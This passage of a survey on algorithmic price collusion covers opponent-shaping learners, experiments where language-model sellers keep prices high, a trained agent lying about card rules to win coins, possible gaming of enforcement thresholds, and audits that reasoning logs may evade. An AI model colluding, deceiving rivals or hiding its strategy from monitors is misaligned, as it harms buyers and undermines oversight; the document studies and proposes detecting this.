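In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned almost the highest payoff in the game. It first cut back its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. The opponent ended with 0.10 per round, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. The shaper earned more than any of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies could. A learner that kept trying defection should eventually discover that defecting earns a higher payoff, so the result may depend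 on how little the opponent explored.

The two players' average payoff was 2.03, about halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection (1) and mutual cooperation (3). If those payoffs were profits, Δ would be about 0.5, so one-sided exploitation could again make buyers pay more.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied the opponent's initial probability of cooperating, setting it to about 75, 50 or 25 percent. The shaper exploited all three opponents, and those that began more cooperatively ended up slightly worse off. Giving a naive learner a summary of past play didn't produce the same effect, which suggests that the shaper succeeded because of its longer training objective and not just because it had better information.

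In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to settle for a hare should do the same. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled for hares, while every pair that included a shaper hunted the stag. This game may be the closest of the five to repeated pricing between patient sellers, which also has better and worse equilibria. The shaper reached the better equilibrium without being rewarded for its partner's payoff. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, however, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation earned it the most, a bonus that a competing firm would not have.

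These experiments are much simpler than a market. They used a single small model that could only choose between two one-word moves, and the games had no customers, costs or range of prices. The main comparisons also paired each shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show whether two language-model shapers would cooperate, as M-FOS agents did, or fight.

### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues wanted language models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They began with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to maximise its own reward while playing against a copy of itself. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in every game tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative but lost that tendency during training. If the same thing happened in a market, firms that bought models and retrained them in this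 way to maximise profit could make them more competitive.

The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, Duque and colleagues' method, to the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B. The trained agents cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma and defected against an agent that always defected, losing only the opening round. Over three runs, their average payoff in self-play was 2.96 per round. Without the shaping term, it was exactly 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Training against older copies of the agent didn't help on its own.

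In each round of another test, Trust-and-Split, two agents exchange messages and then propose how to divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors card, and the coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning card and 1 each to the other. The agents do best over time if they tell the truth and let the one with the winning card take all the coins. Naively trained agents were honest about their cards but still asked for all the coins, and earned 27.5 per round. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6, compared with 49.9 for agents trained to maximise the sum of both rewards.

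Experiments in which a new agent trains against a fixed one are more relevant to competing firms. Piche and colleagues trained a naive learner against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to a low level of reasoning. The learner learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, a naive learner learned to cooperate because cooperation was its best reply. A firm could therefore deploy a fixed agent that trains a competitor's agent to cooperate, much as the fixed shapers in *The Good Shepherd* did.

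Training requires the other agent's payoff for each outcome, which a firm could supply by running both sides in a simulator. After training, the agent needs only its own observations, so a competitor's secrecy would no longer be an obstacle. But the method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs in the prisoner's dilemma ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split broke down into malformed output. The researchers didn't test pricing.

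### High prices without any training to shape

Language models can reach high prices without this kind of training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they wanted to know whether modern AI would collude without the long training that had made Q-learners seem impractical. The agents' only goal was long-run profit, and they could not communicate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that they quickly reached supracompetitive prices. Seemingly harmless changes in the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose, and the agents' written plans often expressed concern about price wars.

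Keppo and colleagues used the same market to test which differences between sellers would lower prices. Their main agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one that considered only the current round, but not the demand formula. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive rounds.

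| Sellers | Average price | Rise above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 1.80 | 22% |
| **Two short-sighted agents** | 1.47 | about 0% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 1.62 | 10% |
| **One sees rival's past prices, one does not** | 1.58 | 7% |
| **32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models** | 1.78 | 21% |
| **Language model and frozen Q-learner** | 1.51 | 2% |
| **Language model and active Q-learner** | 1.58 | 8% |

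The two patient agents met the stopping condition after about 195 rounds on average. Their price gives a Δ of roughly 0.9 under the market's demand formula. This is at the top of the range that Q-learners reached after about 1.5 million rounds.

Among pairs of language models, unequal access to data had the largest effect. In one typical run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The better-informed seller tried raising its price, got no response and settled at 1.55, just below its rival. Hiding a rival's prices from an agent removes most of the rival's ability to influence it through the price history, and here it cut the price increase by about two thirds.

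The pairs with a Q-learner never settled, so the table shows the lower of the two prices in the last round. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learners can't interpret the cooperative signals that language models send. The difference in speed may also matter, since 1,000 rounds gives a Q-learner little time to revise its Q-table.

Prices averaged 2.00 with three agents, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues report these as increases of 36, 11 and 3 percent, but they measure all three from the two-seller Nash price of 1.47. The Nash price falls as more sellers join, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured from those prices, the increases are about 46, 23 and 15 percent, so even five agents kept prices clearly above the competitive level. Three agents charged close to the monopoly price for their market.

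A check with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, gave more extreme results over five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57 percent above the Nash price and well above the monopoly price of 1.93. They lost so many customers that they earned little more than they would have under competition (Δ was about 0.14). Buyers would have been better off paying the monopoly price.

### When sellers use different models

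Competing firms may buy their agents from different vendors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares markets with different mixes of agents, using the cheapest models from four vendors (Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek), set to reason as little as possible. Each market had four sellers. Either all four used the same model, two used one model and two another, or each used a different one, which gives 11 compositions. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table covers the last 50 rounds. The Nash price in these markets is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

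| Models in the market | Mean Δ | Mean price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude only** | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| **Gemini only** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| **DeepSeek only** | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| **GPT only** | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| **Gemini and Claude** | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| **Gemini and DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| **Gemini and GPT** | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| **Claude and DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
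| **Claude and GPT** | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| **GPT and DeepSeek** | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| **All four** | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Δ averaged 0.31 in markets that mixed models and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were present seemed to matter more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, lowered its price over about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped adjusting, which tended to leave the whole market at a high price. Claude always opened at 2.50 and also stopped adjusting early, so a partner that cut prices aggressively at the start could pull its price down further. These explanations are tentative, because most of the differences between mixed and single-model markets were too uncertain to support conclusions on their own.

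In most GPT-only runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, which hurt both buyers and sellers, so GPT's negative Δ doesn't mean that its markets were competitive. When two of the four sellers used GPT, prices rarely settled, whichever model the other two used.

Among the three models that sustained collusive profits, Gemini kept prices highest and earned the least. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to 28 percent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. DeepSeek also out-earned Claude, and Claude out-earned Gemini. This is the same follower's advantage as in the linear price duopoly.

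Little seemed to deter this undercutting. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22 percent of the time, and Claude only 18 percent. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. Prices stayed high mainly because the agents stopped looking for better ones, which is closer to a failure to learn than to collusion in Harrington's sense.

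Leadership worked differently when Keppo and colleagues paired a larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek. In a typical run, the larger model held a steady, high price of about 1.82 while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. The larger model then dropped to 1.75, undercutting the smaller one and taking over the follower's more profitable position. The pair took more than twice as long to settle as two equal models but ended at almost the same price.

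How a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as which model it chooses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller makes every sale and most standard learning algorithms end up charging close to cost. Agents that read the raw price history and posted a new price every round could keep prices high against each other. Agents that read only a summary, and every 25 rounds chose how likely they were to charge each price, moved towards the competitive price.

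When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes posted a high price that the other learned to undercut slightly. The first agent then occasionally cut its price to make sales before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". It resembles the optimizer's mix of high and low prices in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*.

### Anticipation or textbook pricing?

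A language model may keep its price high because it predicts how its rival would react to a cut, or because its training data contained many warnings about price wars. Keppo and colleagues deliberately leave the reason open, since buyers pay the same price either way. But the reason affects how the agent would behave if conditions changed. An agent that predicts its rival's reaction should behave differently against a rival that can't respond, while an agent that relies on those warnings might not.

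Some of the evidence suggests that the agents predict how their rivals will respond. They charged more when instructed to value future profit, as they should if they foresaw retaliation. Bichler and colleagues also matched language models with simple programs that always undercut. The models quickly found that setting a high price would raise the program's price too, and so kept prices from falling to cost.

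In other results, the agents' behavior looks more scripted. One of the agents tested by Keppo and colleagues wrote that it was holding its price to "foster cooperation", although its opponent was a frozen Q-learner that could no longer learn. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Gemini and Claude opened at exactly the same prices in every run, whichever models they faced. In four of the Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described it as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half its Nash profit.

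Simple rules can also explain some of the agents' success. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the behaviour of their slower-updating agents with a short algorithm that favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones. It undercut slow learners profitably without predicting anything about them. The language models' advantage over standard algorithms largely disappeared when those algorithms could calculate what every possible price would have earned.

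The agents' written plans can suggest explanations for their behavior, but they aren't enough to choose between those explanations. Claude was the most collusive of the four models when it competed only with itself, yet its notes mentioned price wars in 4 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for DeepSeek. GPT's plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near its rivals' prices, which fits how its prices drifted. However, in *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found across nine models that how much an agent colluded was largely unrelated to how accurately it described its own reasoning.

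The evidence suggests that some of these agents predict how a rival will react to a price. None of the experiments shows an untrained agent predicting how a rival's notes or weights will change and setting prices to influence that change.

### Written bans and outside enforcement

A firm or regulator could tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues added a short instruction to this effect to GPT-5-mini's prompt, the average price set by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. That was barely above the unit cost of 1 and far below the Nash price. The instruction protected buyers, but a firm would have little reason to keep using it because it left almost no profit.

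*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written ban on collusion made little difference. Two sellers chose how much to produce of two goods and could collude by dividing the market so that each specialised in one good. The researchers compared sellers under no special rules, sellers whose prompts included a written code forbidding collusion, and sellers subject to an outside enforcement program. They tested three models, in matching and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each regime. Collusion scores in the table run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels at the Nash outcome.

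| Sellers | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok-4 Fast** | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| **GPT-5 Mini and Gemini** | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| **Gemini and Grok** | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| **Grok and GPT-5 Mini** | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| **Average** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Severe collusion occurred in half the runs with no rule, 44 percent of those with a ban and about 6 percent of those with enforcement. As in the pricing experiments, using different models did not reliably prevent collusion.

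The two studies reached opposite conclusions about written bans even though both tested GPT-5 Mini. The bans were worded differently, and the kinds of collusion differed too. An agent told not to collude on price can comply by charging less, but an agent that has specialised in the good it makes more cheaply may not treat specialising as collusion. A ban that works in one market may therefore not work in another.

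The enforcement program didn't rely on the agents' goodwill. It monitored the quantities and market shares, and each round it sent both sellers a notice of their current standing. If it found signs of market division, it could issue a warning, then fine the seller 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and finally suspend it from the market. Sellers could recover their standing by competing again. The researchers express the aim as a simple condition:

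pS ≥ collusive profit − competitive profit

Here p is the probability that the program detects collusion and S is the expected cost of the penalty. If collusion earned a seller an extra 100 and the program detected it half the time, the penalty would have to cost at least 200. The condition applies to any agents that respond to profit, whether they predict their rivals or follow a script.

The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, but about a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion. The scores may also overstate the benefit to buyers. The sellers' total profit fell by about 16 percent compared with no rule, but part of that drop was the fines themselves. The program also penalised the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents could have improved their scores without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues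 acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

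## What developers and auditors can detect

The enforcement program that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested used only quantities and market shares. Other observers have different information. A developer has one agent's code, training records and sales logs. A platform or regulator may see every seller's prices but usually none of the code. An evaluator with copies of the agents can run them together and change one thing at a time. Each can detect some signs of coordination between separately built agents. But many tests look for punishment, so they can miss kinds of anticipation that raise prices without it.

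### Reading the training code

LOLA is the easiest kind of shaping to find in code because it adds a term that a naive learner's update lacks. Signs of other shaping methods include a simulated rival that takes learning steps inside the training loop, or a reward summed over many of the rival's updates. A developer who finds the LOLA term can set the look-ahead rate to zero and retrain. Doing this to both sellers in the linear price duopoly lowers the price from 0.727 to 0.667, but a developer can normally change only its own agent.

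Code review doesn't detect agents that learn to shape other agents' learning without a shaping term in their code. The networks that Weis and colleagues trained with A2C used an ordinary learning rule, and the main clue that they might learn shaping was the variety of their training opponents. A naive learner can also learn tit-for-tat, with the punishments encoded in its learned parameters rather than its source code.

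Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, also object that review takes a lot of expert time and may expose trade secrets, and that a neural network's source code reveals little about how the network will behave.

### What market prices show

A regulator can compare prices before and after firms adopt pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations, in which margins in local duopolies rose after both firms adopted such software but not when only one did. In the linear price duopoly, about half of the total price increase occurs when the first seller adopts LOLA. The German pattern therefore fits programs that respond to each other better than it fits one-step anticipation, although the linear model may describe petrol stations poorly.

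Carissimo and colleagues propose a test that a regulator could run using only the two sellers' price records. It checks whether the sellers' price distributions differ statistically, because the most collusive pairs in the simulations had different settings. It also checks whether the average price is far from the competitive level. Two identical LOLA sellers would have the same price distribution, so only the average-price check could detect them.

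Regulators already screen markets for human cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes electricity regulators that look for unusually similar prices and coordinated withholding of capacity, and machine-learning models trained on past procurement cartels. A suspicious pattern leads to a closer audit. But sellers that raise prices in a new way may not resemble those cartels.

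Even a complete price record shows only what the programs did in the situations that arose. A steady price of 0.727 could come from two LOLA sellers, from the correlated price experiments that Light and Wang studied, or from competitive sellers with higher costs. Distinguishing these explanations requires intervening or obtaining more data.

### Forcing a price cut

An evaluator can make one seller cut its price for a round and watch the other's response. Calvano and colleagues used this test to look for punishment among Q-learners. Competitive sellers also tend to charge less when a rival does, so a lower price alone does not show punishment. The evaluator should compare the response with the second seller's best reply.

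In the linear market, the best reply to a price of p is 0.5 + 0.25p. If the evaluator forces one seller's price down to 0.60, the other seller's best reply is 0.65. If the other seller charges 0.55 instead, it gives up 0.01 of profit in that round, so the lower price suggests punishment or a mistake. Forcing a price rise is a useful control because the Q-learners that Grondin and colleagues tested cut their prices after a forced rise too.

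Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) extend the idea to every situation a frozen program can face in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. They record what each seller's program would charge after every possible pair of last prices, and draw an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow. If both sellers always charge the Nash price, every arrow leads straight to the Nash pair. If they punish undercutting, most arrows lead to a low-price pair, from which the sellers return to the high price. An auditor can find this bottleneck without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high.

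Eschenbaum and Meylahn first studied a game with three prices, where they could list all 101 equilibria. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with 15 prices and various discount factors. The size of the largest bottleneck correlated with Δ at 0.67. Among the most patient pairs of learners with a Δ above 0.8, one pair of prices typically lay on the way back from almost all the others.

The method has three important gaps:

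- **Permanent punishment.** If sellers never return to the high price after a cut, the largest part of the graph looks competitive. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive contained a high price protected in this way. The Q-learners rarely learned such strategies.
- **High prices without punishment.** Two frozen LOLA sellers at 0.727 produce the same graph as two sellers at the Nash price, because each keeps its price whatever the other did.
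- **Long memories and continued learning.** With 15 prices and two sellers, one remembered round gives 225 situations and two rounds give 50,625. A language model that reads 100 rounds has far too many to check. A frozen copy also omits whatever the program will learn next.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore offer the graph as a screen to help an authority decide where to investigate, and say that a bottleneck alone does not establish collusion. The authority would also have to confirm that the program it tested is the one in use. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal to warn that a product can behave differently under test. They also note that a simulation covers only a small fraction of the inputs a pricing program will receive.

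### Changing the partner

Another test pairs each agent with one it did not train with. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired Q-learners from separate training runs, the average Δ fell from 0.65 to 0.14. The high prices had depended on how well each agent had adapted to its training partner. Two firms that train their agents separately may therefore collude less than simulations of agents trained together suggest. Keppo and colleagues also found lower prices when they paired a language model with a Q-learner than when they paired two similar language models.

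A fall in price after a program's partner is swapped does not necessarily indicate collusion, because the program may perform badly against an unfamiliar partner. A price that stays high after the swap is also hard to interpret, because an in-context shaper may steer an unfamiliar partner as well as a familiar one.

A more informative version uses a standard naive learner as a probe. The evaluator runs the probe once against another naive learner and once against the suspected shaper, then compares what the probe learns. In the linear market, the probe ends at 0.667 against another naive learner and at 0.679 against a LOLA seller. In ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, the naive language model earned 1.00 per round against another naive model and 0.10 against the shaper. This test can also detect a shaper that no longer updates its parameters, because the probe still learns.

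Developers and auditors can also hide prices to test whether a seller relies on seeing its rival's. A seller that cannot observe its rival's prices, directly or through its own sales, cannot base punishments on them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding past prices from one language model lowered prices. But Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, in *By Fair Means or Foul*, found that deep-learning sellers still reached supracompetitive prices when each could observe only its own price. A seller that doesn't rely on seeing its rival's prices may therefore still keep prices high in some other way.

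### How a regret audit works

A regret audit needs neither code nor a controlled experiment. Hartline and colleagues compare what a seller earned with what it could have earned by systematically changing its prices. They define swap regret as

R = the maximum, over all σ, of the average of u(σ(p), x) − u(p, x)

Here p is the price charged in a round, x is the demand the seller faced, and u is its profit. The rule σ assigns each price a substitute, which replaces that price in every round the seller charged it. Demand in each round reflects the rival's actual price, so the calculation ignores any later retaliation. A seller therefore can't justify refusing a profitable price cut by saying it would have started a price war.

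Swap regret is stricter than plain regret, which considers only a single replacement price for the whole period. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which one seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no plain regret. But it would have earned more by undercutting its rival at 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and swap regret counts that missed profit.

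The audit works as follows:

1. The seller logs each price, the quantity sold and the probability with which its program chose each possible price.
2. The auditor estimates sales at other prices, giving more weight to those the program rarely tried. If the program chose a price with a probability of 1 percent and sold 0.6 units, the auditor records 60 units for that price in that round and none in rounds when the program chose another. On average, this gives the right estimate.
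3. For each price charged, the auditor finds the most profitable substitute and adds up the gains.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible unit cost and keeps the lowest result.
5. The auditor adds a margin for error and compares the total with a threshold.

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will very probably pass, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail. There is no such guarantee for a seller between the two levels.

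The original audit required the seller's program to try every price with some probability. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement by making pessimistic assumptions about untested prices. The auditor assumes an untested price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the program had some chance of charging. If there is no such price, it assumes every buyer would have bought. A seller that never charges less than 0.727 would therefore appear to be missing large profits, and it has to try lower prices to show that they are not worthwhile.

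Chassang and Ortner propose building a safeguard into the pricing system. A "pricing wrapper" would adjust the program's recommendations before they reach the market, so that the combined system has little regret. Regulators would not need to understand the original program.

A developer can run the regret audit on its own logs, because the audit requires no information about the rival's program. So Harrington's managers could have discovered that their programs were not making profitable price cuts, but they had little reason to look while profits were rising.

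### How little regret anticipation can leave

In the linear price duopoly, two LOLA sellers with η = 0.5 each charge 0.727 and earn 0.4628. If the rival's price stays the same, a seller could earn at most 0.4649, by charging 0.682. Its regret, the profit it forgoes by not switching to that price, is about 0.0021, or less than 0.5 percent of its profit, even though prices are 9 percent above the Nash level. When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.00, each earns 0.50 but could earn 0.5625 by charging 0.75, so the regret is 12.5 percent of profit.

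A limit on regret that looks strict can permit a noticeable overcharge. Each seller's regret in this market equals 0.5625 times the square of the overcharge, which is the gap between the common price and the Nash price. Halving the overcharge therefore divides regret by four but reduces the harm to buyers only by about half. At a common price of 0.727, buyers lose 0.079 in consumer surplus, about 38 times either seller's regret.

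The price experiments that make an audit possible can also make a regret this small hard to detect. Suppose a competitive seller charges the Nash price in 90 percent of rounds and, in the rest, tries ten prices spread evenly from 0.55 to 1.00. Those experiments alone give it a regret of about 0.0032. A LOLA seller running the same experiments has a regret of about 0.0048. If the auditor sets r at 0.0032 so that the competitive seller passes, a seller is sure to fail only above 0.0064, so the LOLA seller might not fail. A seller that charges the monopoly price outside its experiments has a regret of about 0.058 and clearly fails.

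Small regrets also require much more data. The number of rounds that Hartline and colleagues prove to be sufficient is

T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k · p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price, α is the permitted chance of error and π is the lowest probability with which the program tries any price. Take eleven prices no higher than 1, an error rate of 5 percent and a π of 1 percent. To be sure of catching a regret of 0.0021, the auditor would need about 20 trillion rounds. A regret of 0.0625 requires about 21 billion, or 680 years at one price per second. These are worst-case guarantees, and real audits may need far less data. Hartline and colleagues' 2025 simulations used a million rounds, but they still recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent transactions.

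Uncertainty about costs is another difficulty. A price of 0.727 would be an exact best reply if the seller's unit cost were 0.091 instead of zero, so an auditor who cannot rule out that cost would estimate no regret. The auditor would have to accept a unit cost of 0.50 to reach the same estimate for the monopoly price.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learners. The seller they audited had a true cost of 0.10, and its estimated regret at that cost was about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost, but pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible. They recommend investigating costs in each market, and suggest requiring outside vendors' programs to record the costs that sellers enter.

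### Why both sellers have to pass

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the learner already charges its best reply to the optimizer's prices, so it would pass an audit if a regulator examined only that seller. Its developer would see unusually high profits in its logs but find nothing wrong.

The optimizer earns about 0.37 per round but could have earned nearly 1 by always undercutting slightly. Its regret is therefore about 0.63, and it fails the audit by a wide margin. The audit easily detects this arrangement if it covers both sellers, even though neither makes threats. The LOLA sellers are hard to catch because their prices are close to best replies.

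If both sellers' swap regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game. In such an equilibrium, sellers may respond to shared information, such as the day of the week, but neither can gain by changing its own price in any situation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues stress that competitive prices are guaranteed only if both sellers' swap regret approaches zero.

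Auditing both sellers for plain regret would not be enough. Hartline and colleagues constructed a market in which one seller steers a mean-based learner into charging more than the equilibrium price in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, yet their plain regret approaches zero, so both would pass the audit. At least one of them must fail an audit of swap regret.

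### Reading what an agent writes

Language-model agents can leave written explanations of their prices. If one described a plan to keep prices high until a rival's next retraining, it would be a strong lead. Keppo and colleagues treat such reasoning as only suggestive, because it does not establish what caused the price. They point out that enforcement against human firms also targets conduct, since nobody can verify how executives reached a decision.

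A pricing agent might also work out a strategy without writing it down, or write an explanation that leaves the strategy out. More capable models could make this problem worse. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a report that draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how well current oversight would hold up as AI advances and what could weaken it. Auditors should still keep and search the logs, but an innocent explanation, or the lack of any explanation, doesn't show that an agent isn't colluding.

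The table compares tests for four ways sellers might reach high prices. Researchers have run some of these tests on Q-learners and language models, but not on trained shapers in a pricing market, so many entries are predictions.

| Test | One-step anticipation | Learned tit-for-tat | Learner and optimizer | In-context shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training code** | Shows the shaping term | May look ordinary | May show how the optimizer chose its prices | May look ordinary; varied training opponents are a clue |
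| **Forced price cut** | No punishment | Punishment | No punishment | Reaction may depend on a long history |
| **Regret audit of both sellers** | May pass because regret is small | Fails at clearly collusive prices | Learner passes, optimizer fails | Fails if prices are far from best replies |
| **Naive learner as partner** | Partner charges slightly more | Partner may learn to charge the high price | Partner charges much more | Partner may cooperate or be exploited |
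| **Written reasoning** | None | Usually none | None | Only from language models, and possibly incomplete |

A developer with LOLA's code would easily find the one-step anticipation, but a regulator with only prices and sales might miss it. Learned tit-for-tat is easier to detect from the agent's behaviour than from its code, which may show no obvious sign of it. In-context shaping is probably the hardest for a developer to recognise without running the agent against others.

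### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Even clear evidence of shaping might not show that a firm broke the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers agreements that restrain trade. Hartline and colleagues' 2024 paper describes how US courts found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement in 1939 and 1946 but later required one. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts may infer an agreement from similar prices only when additional evidence, known as a plus factor, makes independent action unlikely.

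Part of the reason is practical. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Shaping another agent's learning is a more deliberate form of the same foresight. Harrington concludes that programs do not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act when they collude through pricing rules they chose without human involvement.

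EU law prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", a broader category of coordination. According to Schlechtinger and colleagues, high prices are generally "legally neutral" if nobody can identify coordination. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Marty and Warin, 2025) explains that in some cases a concerted practice may require little communication. In *Eturas* (2016), an online booking system capped the discounts that travel agencies could offer at 3 percent and notified them of the cap. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the cap and did not object could be part of a concerted practice.

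A firm that installs a shaping agent on its own has made no such arrangement, even if its competitor does the same. US and EU rules on unilateral conduct mainly cover firms that hold or seek monopoly power, or that dominate a market, and a seller in an evenly divided duopoly may not be one of them. Two independent LOLA sellers charging 0.727 would therefore probably be acting lawfully in both jurisdictions.

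How the firms made shaping possible could affect whether there is evidence of coordination. Standard LOLA needs the rival's payoffs and parameters, and firms that exchanged them would create such evidence. Marty and Warin say that signalling through algorithms, or deliberately making a program easy for competitors to interpret, might also count as a plus factor. An agent that infers its rival's behaviour from public prices leaves no such evidence. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that courts might one day treat deploying an algorithm as communicating any threat it contains, but that argument would not apply to a seller that makes no threats.

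The best-known US case concerns shared data and involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software let competing landlords share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current non-public data to set rents. The case therefore does not settle whether separately built agents may legally use public information to learn to charge high prices.

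### Proposals to change the legal test

Some proposals would make it easier to act against high prices without proof of an agreement. Marty and Warin discuss shifting the burden of proof when firms in a concentrated market rely heavily on pricing algorithms and keep prices higher than their costs explain. The firms would have to show that their programs operate independently and promote competition. Two LOLA sellers could truthfully show that their programs operate independently, so the result would depend on whether they could show that the programs promote competition. A wrongly suspected firm might also struggle to explain a complex program, and the threat of liability could discourage useful software.

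Other proposals would require some randomness in prices, restrict programs that respond instantly to competitors, or stop competitors from using the same pricing service. These might disrupt punishment or the sharing of confidential data, but they would do little about one-step anticipation, which works through gradual price changes and requires no common vendor. San Francisco went further and banned automated rent-setting. Hartline and colleagues object that such a ban also excludes programs that would increase competition.

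Tools that work against human cartels may not transfer easily to learning agents. Competition authorities often offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, and Idowu and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. But a firm that independently trained a shaper has no conspiracy to reveal. Idowu and colleagues also warn that developers can copy, modify or restart a sanctioned agent at almost no cost, so it is unclear when a penalty should carry over to the new version. An audit of one version may also not apply to the next if the next has learned something new.

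*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) argues for requiring pricing programs to have vanishing swap regret. This would give a measurable answer to Judge Breyer's question, because the test measures whether each price was a good response to the market without counting the rival's later reactions. A firm could comply whatever its competitors did and keep its source code private. In *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), Rice University economist Mallesh Pai says it is very hard for a regulator to intervene without some notion of a threat or an agreement, but a regret rule would require neither.

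The rule would catch some sellers that have done nothing anticompetitive. A program that optimises badly can fail the rule, although Hartline and colleagues reply that firms have little reason to use one when good algorithms are available. That reply does not apply to a new seller that deliberately charges less than its most profitable price today to win repeat customers.

A regret rule could also penalise anticipation that helps buyers. In the linear quantity market, two LOLA sellers produce 0.40 each and drive the price from 0.333 down to 0.20. Each earns 0.08 but could earn 0.09 by cutting its output to 0.30 if the other still produced 0.40. By the same measure, each seller's regret would be 12.5 percent of its profit, the same as at the monopoly price in the price market.
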